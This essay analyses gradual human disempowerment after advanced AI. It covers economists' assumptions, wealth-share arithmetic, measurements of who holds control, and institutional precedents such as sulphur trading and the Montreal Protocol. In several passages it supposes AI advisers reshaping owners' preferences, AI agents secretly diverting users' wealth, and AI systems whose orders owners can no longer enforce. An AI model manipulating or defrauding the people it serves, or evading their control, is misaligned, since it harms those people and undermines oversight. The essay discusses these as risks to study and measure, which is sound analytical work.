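In February 2026, Jan Kulveit, who co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*, published *Post-AGI economics as if nothing ever happens*, which criticises how economists approach these questions. He accepts that their mathematics is usually right, but argues that their models carry over assumptions that hold in a human economy and may fail in one run by AI, and that economists often don't notice they are making these assumptions.

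Stable preferences are one such assumption. A five-year-old has preferences, but her parents can usually change them, often just by pointing out consequences or showing her something new. People might be in the same position with AI systems that understand the world far better than they do. An owner whose AI adviser shaped what they wanted could approve of every decision and still have little influence. Property rights are another such assumption, because taking them as given means assuming something about who governs.

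Kulveit also doubts that the usual division between capital and labour will survive. A tractor is capital because someone owns it and it makes few decisions, while a farmer can learn new tasks and can't be owned. An AI system might be owned like a tractor and learn new tasks like a farmer. If some systems spent money pursuing their own goals, economists would have to count them as consumers too.

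In a footnote, he cites Daron Acemoglu's *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024) and the essay by Trammell and Patel as examples of such work. In the comments, he put the chance that the essay's central assumptions hold at roughly one in a hundred. Zvi Mowshowitz had similarly complained in *Dos Capital* that key assumptions in such debates often go unstated and are sometimes absurd.

One commenter, an economist who works on advanced AI, largely agreed with Kulveit and blamed academic publishing. Reviewers dislike unfamiliar models, so small changes to an accepted one are much easier to publish. Another reader was disappointed that Kulveit hadn't shown which conclusions fail. Predictions of very fast growth or a shrinking labour share, for instance, don't seem to depend on whether AI systems are consumers or can change what people want.

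That reader is right about Restrepo's main result, which requires only growing computing power and competitive markets. The labour share would tend to zero no matter who bought the output. Kulveit's objection is stronger against the next step, from "people own the capital" to "people are in charge", because that step depends on preferences and property rights.

Trammell and Patel only partly deserve the charge that economists ignore institutions. They discuss whether democracy could outlast the need for workers, and warn against assuming that it will. They think redistribution could get easier while democracy lasts, because a government would no longer have to let people keep most of their earnings to make them work hard. They also argue that people whose work nobody needs can still have power, because they could cause serious disruption. Standard models can also predict rapid change. Cunningham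 adds AI that can do every human job to an ordinary growth model and finds that output is soon roughly doubling every year.

### Would people who spend their money be outcompeted?

Even if property rights hold and AI advisers are honest, people who live off their wealth could own a shrinking share of the total while others reinvest nearly all of theirs. Astral Codex Ten's *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World* describes an argument that the distribution of wealth would stay fixed, because everyone would have an equally good AI adviser and earn the same return. But that would also require everyone to spend the same fraction of their wealth. Trammell and Patel expect those who save most to end up owning nearly everything.

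How long this takes depends on the gap in spending. Imagine that ordinary people hold 90% of all wealth and consume 3% of it a year. The other 10% belongs to funds that consume 1% and reinvest the rest. If both earn a return *r*, people's wealth grows at *r* − 3% and the funds' at *r* − 1%. After *t* years, the ratio between them is

people's wealth / funds' wealth = 9*e*^(−0.02*t*),

which reaches 1 after about 110 years. If people consumed only 0.1 percentage points more than the funds, it would take about 2,200 years.

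People could lose relative influence without becoming poorer. With a return of 5%, they would be about nine times as rich after the 110 years as at the start, and would live much better. If the return were only 2%, their wealth would shrink by 1% a year, and they would have to cut their spending.

The return *r* drops out of the formula, so faster growth doesn't bring the date forward if both groups keep consuming the same fractions of their wealth. The return matters a great deal if they base their spending on something else.

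| What each group consumes | Return of 5% | Return of 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 3% and 1% of wealth | Level after 110 years | Level after 110 years |
| 60% and 20% of income | Level after 110 years | Level after 11 years |
| A fixed amount, 3% and 1% of starting wealth | People's share settles at 82% | People's share settles at almost 90% |

Fast growth speeds up people's decline if they let their spending grow with their income, but protects them if they are content with a fixed standard of living, because their spending soon becomes tiny compared with their wealth. Real people would probably fall somewhere in between. Competition therefore doesn't force owners who spend on human ends out of the economy on any particular schedule, and modest restraint delays their decline considerably.

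Dishonest or careless agents would shorten that time. Suppose people and funds both consume 1%, but people's AI agents also divert 2% of their wealth every year without their noticing. If the money is wasted, people's share of all wealth falls to half after 110 years, as before. If it goes to the funds, this takes only 29 years. Catalini and colleagues' worry about checking is therefore at least as important as how much people spend.

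An extra tax of 2% a year on the funds' wealth would remove the gap by making both groups grow at the same rate, even if the government gave the proceeds to nobody. A rule that made everyone spend at least 3% would do the same. But owners can move their capital abroad, and fast growth makes this easier. Trammell and Patel describe an investor with equal amounts in two countries who sends all new investment to the one with lower taxes. The investor would have twice as much there after around a decade at a 5% return, but in less than a year at 100%.

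Land can't move, which makes it easier to tax and a good thing to own. If people owned all the land and never sold it, they could spend all the rent and still receive land's full share of the economy's income. That share is small now, because land and other natural resources together receive only about 5% of global income. Trammell and Patel expect the figure to stay low for a long time, then approach 100% if robot factories and solar panels eventually fill the world. Cunningham also expects land, energy and minerals to limit growth eventually. People who kept their land until then would be in a strong position, but tenants would not. People with more income have more influence over how a market allocates land, and the machines' owners could outbid the tenants.

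### Telling the outcomes apart

Three outcomes are possible once machines do most of the work: people in general keep their influence, only a few people do, or nobody does. The labour share could approach zero in all three, so it can't be used to distinguish them. It is more useful as an early warning, alongside a measure of how close capital has come to replicating itself, which Trammell discusses in Forethought's *Will automation cause runaway inequality*. One version would be to track how many hours of human work, including suppliers' work, it takes to build and equip another data centre.

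The following measurements would say more about who is in charge.

| What to measure | People in general | A few people | Nobody |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who receives income from capital | Most households, in amounts they could live on | A small group of owners | Mostly funds and companies that reinvest it and pay nobody |
| What happens when owners give an order their AI systems advise against | Systems carry it out, including for small owners who vote together | Systems carry it out for large owners only | Owners no longer give such orders, or can't make them stick |
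| Losses that random audits find | Small for everyone | Small for large owners, bigger for the rest | Large for everyone, or nobody can do the audit |
| Public spending as taxes on wages dry up | Still follows elections | Follows the wishes of a few | Stays the same whoever is in office |

Governments already collect some of the data for the first row, though data on private companies and family trusts is hard to get. The second row matters most for distinguishing rule by a few from rule by nobody, because a register of owners would look the same in both cases. A pension fund could start testing this now by picking some of its AI-managed holdings at random, ordering a change that the system advises against, and recording how long the change takes, what it costs and whether it is still in place a year later.

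## Can institutions correct the process while it runs?

Knowing who is in charge only helps if someone can act on it in time. Tom Davidson is fairly hopeful that someone can, while Kulveit and colleagues fear that governments will have less and less reason to help. One reason for hope is that governments enormously reduced two kinds of pollution that nobody had intended.

### Sulphur dioxide and the tall chimneys

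Coal-burning power stations release sulphur dioxide, which causes acid rain. *The SO2 Allowance Trading System* (Schmalensee and Stavins, 2012) describes American acid rain as largely the result of an earlier attempt to correct local air pollution. Rules from the 1970s limited the concentration of the gas in local air, so electricity companies built more than 400 tall chimneys. Local readings improved, but the gas came down as acid tens or hundreds of miles away.

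A 1990 law instead set a national limit on tons of emissions and gave power stations allowances, each permitting one ton. A company that could cut emissions cheaply could sell its spare allowances to one that couldn't, or save them for later. Each plant had to measure its emissions continuously, and once a year the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) checked them against the owner's allowances.

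Owners without enough allowances to cover their emissions paid an automatic fine. EPA's *Acid Rain and Related Programs* (2015) gives the 2009 fine as $3,517 a ton, while an allowance cost $61 at the end of that year. These owners also had to hand over allowances for the uncovered tons, so they gained nothing by falling short. All 3,572 generating units complied in 2009, and their emissions were 67% below the 1980 level.

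Trading wasn't the only cause, because railway deregulation had also made it cheap to transport low-sulphur coal from Wyoming and Montana. Schmalensee and Stavins put the programme's yearly cost at $0.5 to 2 billion and its benefits at $59 to 116 billion. More than 95% of the benefits were health improvements that lawmakers hadn't expected, because sulphur dioxide also forms fine particles that people breathe in. The programme counted tons at the source, so it reduced this harm before people understood it. The benefit to lakes and forests, which was the law's main purpose, was probably smaller than the cost.

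The programme couldn't adapt to this discovery because the law gave the agency no power to lower the limit. Congress didn't pass a stricter limit, so the agency tried to impose one by regulation in 2005. In July 2008 a court struck that regulation down, and the price of an allowance fell from $315 to $115 in a day. Later rules left little reason to trade, and by 2012 an allowance sold for $0.56. Emissions still kept falling as other rules took over and the energy sector changed. EPA's *Acid Rain Program Results* puts the total reduction at over 95%.

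### The Montreal Protocol

The second success is the Montreal Protocol of 1987, a treaty to phase out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, which protects people from ultraviolet light. Governments report how much of each chemical their companies make, import and export, and they enforce the limits at home. Members may not trade the controlled chemicals with countries outside the treaty, which gave countries a reason to join. A fund helps poorer countries with the cost. According to the Ozone Secretariat, members agreed in November 2026 on $695 million for the next three years, nearly half of it left over from earlier years.

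Countries have phased out more than 99% of the controlled chemicals. The UN's weather agency expects the ozone layer to return to its 1980 state by about 2040 over most of the world and by 2066 over the Antarctic, if current policies continue (WMO, 2025).

Scientists also measure the chemicals in the air, so they can check what governments report. In 2018 they found that emissions of one banned chemical, CFC-11, had been rising for about five years, although countries had reported almost no production. Scientists used measurements from South Korea and Japan to trace much of the rise to eastern China. Chinese authorities tightened enforcement, and by 2019 global emissions had fallen sharply.

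This check is now at risk. At the November meeting, members discussed a gap between reported and observed emissions of HFC-23, a powerful greenhouse gas, but agreed only to ask for more analysis and encourage countries to share data voluntarily. They couldn't agree on arrangements for new monitoring stations or measures against illegal trade. Arete News' *Ozone recovery advances as the global monitoring network shrinks* (2026) reports WMO's warning that the ability to track the recovery is disappearing. Emissions of chemicals that factories use as raw materials are also rising, and Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026) describes research suggesting that these emissions and space debris could delay the recovery by up to a decade.

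### Shared pastures and a shared atmosphere

People who share a resource can sometimes correct the process without a government. In 1968 the ecologist Garrett Hardin argued that herders would ruin a shared pasture, because each gains from adding another cow while all of them share the damage. Many readers concluded that only state control or private ownership could save it. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom collected cases in which users had managed such resources themselves. In the Swiss village of Törbel, a rule from 1517 allowed people to send only as many cows to the summer pasture as they could feed over the winter. A local official fined anyone who sent more, and kept half of the fine.

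Ostrom studied arrangements that failed as well as ones that lasted. Those that lasted usually had clear limits on who could use the resource, rules that the users helped to make, and monitors who answered to the users. Punishments started mild and increased with repeated offences. *From Firms to Computation* (Harré, 2025) proposes using Ostrom's principles to govern AI agents inside and between companies. The principles would work better among a few companies that know one another than on the open internet. An operator can run thousands of copies of an AI agent under different names, which makes monitoring harder than it was in Törbel, where villagers could count their neighbours' cows.

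Unlike these successes, efforts to cut global carbon dioxide emissions have failed. Emissions from fossil fuels are more than 60% higher than in 1990. Fuel records give a good estimate of what each country emits, so measurement isn't the main obstacle. The European Union has roughly halved emissions from the industries in its emissions trading system since 2005, so the method can work where an authority can enforce it.

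Countries hold back from cutting emissions because most of the benefit goes to other countries. Suppose cutting a ton costs a country $20 and prevents $100 of damage worldwide, but only 2% of that damage would have fallen on that country. It pays $20 to gain $2. The sulphur law avoided most of this problem because one government could act for both the polluters and most of the people downwind. The US House of Representatives passed that law by 401 votes to 21. A carbon trading bill passed the House by only 219 to 212 in 2009 and never became law.

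Gradual disempowerment looks more like the carbon problem. AI is useful to whoever adopts it, the loss of influence falls on many people, and a country that slows down alone may lose business to others.

### Regulators have competitors too

Public choice theory applies economists' usual assumptions about self-interest to politicians and officials. Suppose a new rule would cost five companies £20 million each and save 50 million people £4 each. The rule would save £200 million in total and cost £100 million, but each company has a reason to spend millions fighting it, while hardly anyone will write a letter to save £4. Mancur Olson explained in 1965 why small groups with a lot at stake organise more easily. George Stigler went further in 1971, arguing that industries often obtain regulation for their own benefit, for example to keep out new competitors.

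AI companies and their investors now spend heavily on politics. In August 2025 the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and others launched Leading the Future, a campaign group with more than $100 million to support candidates who favour light regulation. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to a group on the other side. AI companies therefore don't always lobby for the same policies, but voters who want something no AI company wants have no comparable fund.

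States compete as well. More than 30 American states exempt data centres from sales tax. Delaware is the legal home of most large American companies, but several had moved elsewhere or threatened to. In March 2025 it passed a law that made it harder for shareholders to sue controlling owners. The law bears directly on whether ownership keeps people in charge, because it weakened a way for small owners to object.

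Even the success with sulphur can be reversed. Reilly (2026), in *Air pollution spikes as Trump doubles down on coal power*, reports that sulphur dioxide emissions from American coal plants rose by 18% in 2025, from about 597,000 to 705,000 tons. President Trump and Republicans in Congress argued that the country needed coal power to dominate in AI. Demand from data centres was probably one reason coal plants ran more. One plant in Texas blamed a broken monitor for an apparent rise of about 12,500 tons, but excluding that amount, total emissions still rose by 16%.

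Emissions grew disproportionately at 71 plants with presidential exemptions from limits on mercury and other toxic pollutants, though the agency says those limits had little or nothing to do with sulphur. A spokesperson called the focus on a single year misleading, and emissions remain far below those of a decade ago. The agency has also stopped its quarterly updates to a spreadsheet of each plant's emissions. The data were still available, but Reilly needed a former employee's help to extract them.

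Public choice theory explains these setbacks better than it explains why the original laws passed. They passed partly because lawmakers compensated those who stood to lose. Electricity companies received their allowances free, which won political support, and the Montreal Protocol's fund similarly compensated poorer countries. Competition between states doesn't always prevent regulation either. In September 2025, California passed a law that requires the largest AI developers to publish their safety plans, although many of them are based there and could threaten to leave.

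More than 200 economists and AI researchers, including 16 Nobel laureates, signed an open letter calling for new incentives and institutions to steer AI, according to ABC News' *Economists say 'we must act now' on AI's economic impact* (2026). Some executives at Anthropic, Google and OpenAI also signed. But the letter is four sentences long and mentions no particular rule, so signing it didn't require anyone to give anything up.

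### Separate markets and equal budgets

Several researchers have designed corrections for economies in which AI agents do much of the trading. In *Virtual Agent Economies*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) expect agents to trade freely in the ordinary economy unless people decide otherwise. They propose separate markets where agents could use their own currency, with controls on exchanging it for ordinary money. These controls could keep a chain reaction like the 2010 flash crash from spreading from the agents' markets to people's savings.

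A completely closed market would be useless, because agents have to buy and sell things that people want. How open it becomes depends on everyone's choices, and a company that connected its agents directly to ordinary customers could take business from companies that kept theirs separate. Tomašev and colleagues recognise this as a collective action problem. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Australian government, explains that one organisation can control all its own agents and several can agree on rules for a shared platform, but no central authority exists on the open internet. A limited form of separation already works where one body runs the market, as when stock exchanges halt trading because prices are moving too fast.

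The second part of the proposal aims for fairness by giving each user the same amount of the agents' currency, which their agents would use to bid for shared resources such as computing power or data. The idea comes from the philosopher Ronald Dworkin, who considered a result fair if nobody would prefer someone else's purchases and leftover money to their own. In the earlier bread example, equal budgets would give Anna and Ben 50 loaves each instead of 90 and 10.

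Equal budgets don't guarantee equal results. If Anna's agent got 20% more out of every unit of currency, she would do better than Ben in every auction. Tomašev and colleagues admit this weakness, and add that people without agents would need some other form of protection. Poor users might also sell their currency for ordinary money, which would bring the old inequality back, so the auctions depend on keeping the two currencies separate.

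The Wharton business school in Pennsylvania has run a small version of this proposal since 2013. It gives its MBA students nearly equal budgets of artificial money, and a computer finds prices for places on courses. The school can do this because it controls every place and knows who every student is. *AI Agent Economics* (2026) describes a test with AI agents that is further from the proposal. The test gives six identical agents 38 units of energy each and takes 3 a day from each, so an agent that earns nothing runs out within 13 days. It can test whether agents that start equal become unequal, but the agents trade for themselves, so it can't show whether equal budgets treat people fairly.

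### Paying for benefit and taxing what doesn't serve people

*Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) proposes changing what companies earn money for. An AI intermediary would bargain on behalf of thousands of customers and pay suppliers according to how much they had improved those customers' lives, judged by the customers' own values. A gym, for example, would earn money for keeping its members fit and nothing for memberships that went unused. Because the intermediary would represent so many people, it could also get terms that no single customer could.

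The weak point is the measurement, because once payment depends on a well-being score, suppliers have a reason to raise the score without improving well-being, such as by choosing customers who were going to do well anyway. Edelman and colleagues list resistance to manipulation among the open problems and say that few implementations exist.

Researchers have tested one part of this by using a language model to interview a representative sample of Americans about how ChatGPT should answer difficult moral questions. The interview questions covered what people focused on when making such choices, which often led them to give reasons instead of slogans. Of the participants, 89% considered the process and its result fair, even if their own value hadn't won. This is encouraging for finding out what people value, but the trial didn't test whether a company can be paid for providing it.

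Payment by results has worked for simpler goals. From 2010, investors funded support for prisoners leaving Peterborough prison in England, and would get their money back only if reoffending fell. Reconvictions fell by 9% compared with similar prisoners elsewhere, and the investors were repaid. Reconvictions were counted from court records, which the people providing the support couldn't easily change, but there is no similar record of whether an AI companion has improved someone's life.

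Edelman and colleagues also suggest higher taxes on activity that is detached from people's interests, such as purely speculative trading, or that works against them, such as addictive products. But it is difficult to separate such activity from the rest. Suppose a £100 sale between two automated firms is taxed £20, while a sale that involves a human customer is untaxed. If a firm can hire someone to sign as the customer for £2, it saves £18 without changing anything else about the sale.

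Taxed activity can also move abroad. When Sweden taxed share trading in the 1980s, much of the trading in Swedish shares moved to London. Britain's tax on shares has lasted much longer because it applies to shares in British companies wherever the trade takes place. A tax on automated firms would similarly have to depend on something the firms can't move, such as where their customers live or what land they use.

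### Delegates and early warnings

An AI delegate could bargain for one person in thousands of small matters. In an example from Tomašev and colleagues, two people want the same holiday accommodation, and their agents find that one of them cares much more about being near the beach. The other person gives way and receives some of the agents' currency, which they can spend on something that matters more to them. Edelman and colleagues imagine similar delegates representing citizens when a company plans a project that could affect millions of people before regulators can respond.

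Easier bargaining would make Coase's solution to pollution, in which the people harmed negotiate with the polluter, more practical. A thousand households downstream would struggle to organise a payment to the factory to pollute less, but their delegates could do it in seconds. However, a delegate that faithfully served one household might advise it to let the others pay. The delegates would need a binding rule, for instance that everyone pays their share once two thirds have agreed.

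The delegates would also have to be about equally good at bargaining. Tomašev and colleagues cite early evidence that more capable assistants get better deals for their users, and a small advantage in each negotiation adds up over thousands. People already use assistants that shop for them, but nobody has tried large-scale bargaining between delegates over public decisions. A delegate can also change what its user wants, and then bargain successfully for the wrong thing.

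People could use early warnings to decide when to act. One approach is to measure whether governments do what citizens want. In 2014, the political scientists Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page compared 1,779 proposed policy changes in the United States with opinion polls. After accounting for the wishes of the rich and of organised groups, they found that average citizens had almost no independent influence. Critics replied that middle-income and rich Americans agree on about nine proposals in ten, which leaves few cases for telling their influence apart. A more serious flaw in the measure as an early warning is that citizens' measured influence would rise if AI systems persuaded them to want whatever the government was going to do.

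A better measure would record what happens when people change their minds. A city could let randomly chosen residents overrule some of its AI system's decisions about bus routes, and count how many of the changes were still in force a year later. Companies also have some useful data. Anthropic has published figures since 2025 on how often people hand whole tasks to its AI, Claude, but those figures describe use of one company's product, and the company decides what to release.

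The remedies differ most in what someone must be able to observe.

| Remedy | What someone must observe | Tried so far |
|---|---|---|
| Sulphur trading | Tons from each power station | Yes, nationally |
| Montreal Protocol | Production and trade, with checks on the air | Yes, worldwide |
| Separate agent markets | Every exchange with the ordinary economy | Partly, as trading halts on stock exchanges |
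| Equal budgets | Which person is behind each agent | Yes, for university courses |
| Payment for benefit | Whether customers are better off, and why | Only for simple outcomes |
| Taxes on detached activity | Whether a transaction serves any person in the end | Only for broad groups, such as share trades |
| AI delegates | Whose interests the delegate serves | For shopping, not for public decisions |
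| Measures of influence | What would have happened if people had chosen differently | For government policy, with disputed results |

Instruments can count tons and customs officers can inspect shipments, but most of the newer remedies depend on judgements about people's interests or about events that didn't happen. The companies involved would often hold the best evidence for those judgements.

### Harms that a tax can't price

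Setting a corrective tax requires putting a value on the harm, which is very difficult when the product changes what people want. Suppose someone would pay £10 a month today to avoid becoming dependent on an AI companion. A year later they are dependent on it and would pay £30 a month to keep it. The first figure supports a tax of £10 a month, the second suggests that the company has benefited them, and prices can't settle which should count.

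Harm to people's political influence creates a different problem, because people need that influence to get the tax passed. In the earlier factory example, a tax of 4 per unit removed the whole loss of 8. Suppose the tax citizens can get passed shrinks in proportion to their influence.

| Influence citizens still have | Tax they obtain | Loss that remains |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 4 | 0 |
| 50% | 2 | 2 |
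| 25% | 1 | 4.5 |
| 0% | 0 | 8 |

Citizens suffer only a quarter of the total damage while losing the first half of their influence. The rest comes later, when they are less able to respond to it.

Fixed limits avoid some of these difficulties. Democracies forbid buying votes rather than taxing it, even when both buyer and seller are happy with the price. A rule that people must be able to dismiss the AI system that runs their city's water supply would work the same way, since nobody would have to calculate what the power to dismiss it is worth. Limits still need enforcement, but a constitutional rule can be harder to weaken than a tax rate.

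### How fast correction would have to be

The sulphur programme reached its long-term target in 2007, 17 years after the law passed. In that time, a harm that doubled every five years would have grown about tenfold, and one that doubled every year would have grown more than 130,000-fold. Institutions can keep pace with a fast-growing harm only if they start early or work much faster than this.

The record on pricing software isn't reassuring. Researchers had evidence of higher margins at German petrol stations by 2020, about three years after the software spread there, yet separate programs that learn from public prices probably remain legal. Competition authorities might reasonably want more evidence before they ban anything, but this case is fairly simple because the prices are public and the harm is financial.

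Better evidence would include the dates when independent researchers first measured each harm, when a binding rule took effect, and when the harm began to fall. If the time between the first and last dates fell below the harm's doubling time, correction would be keeping pace. The harm would also have to fall in places where the rule doesn't require monitoring, since the tall chimneys improved every local reading.

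A government would provide especially convincing evidence that institutions can correct the process while it runs if it tightened a rule that large AI companies had spent heavily to stop, and kept publishing the data when the results were embarrassing, even while neighbouring countries offered those companies looser regulation.
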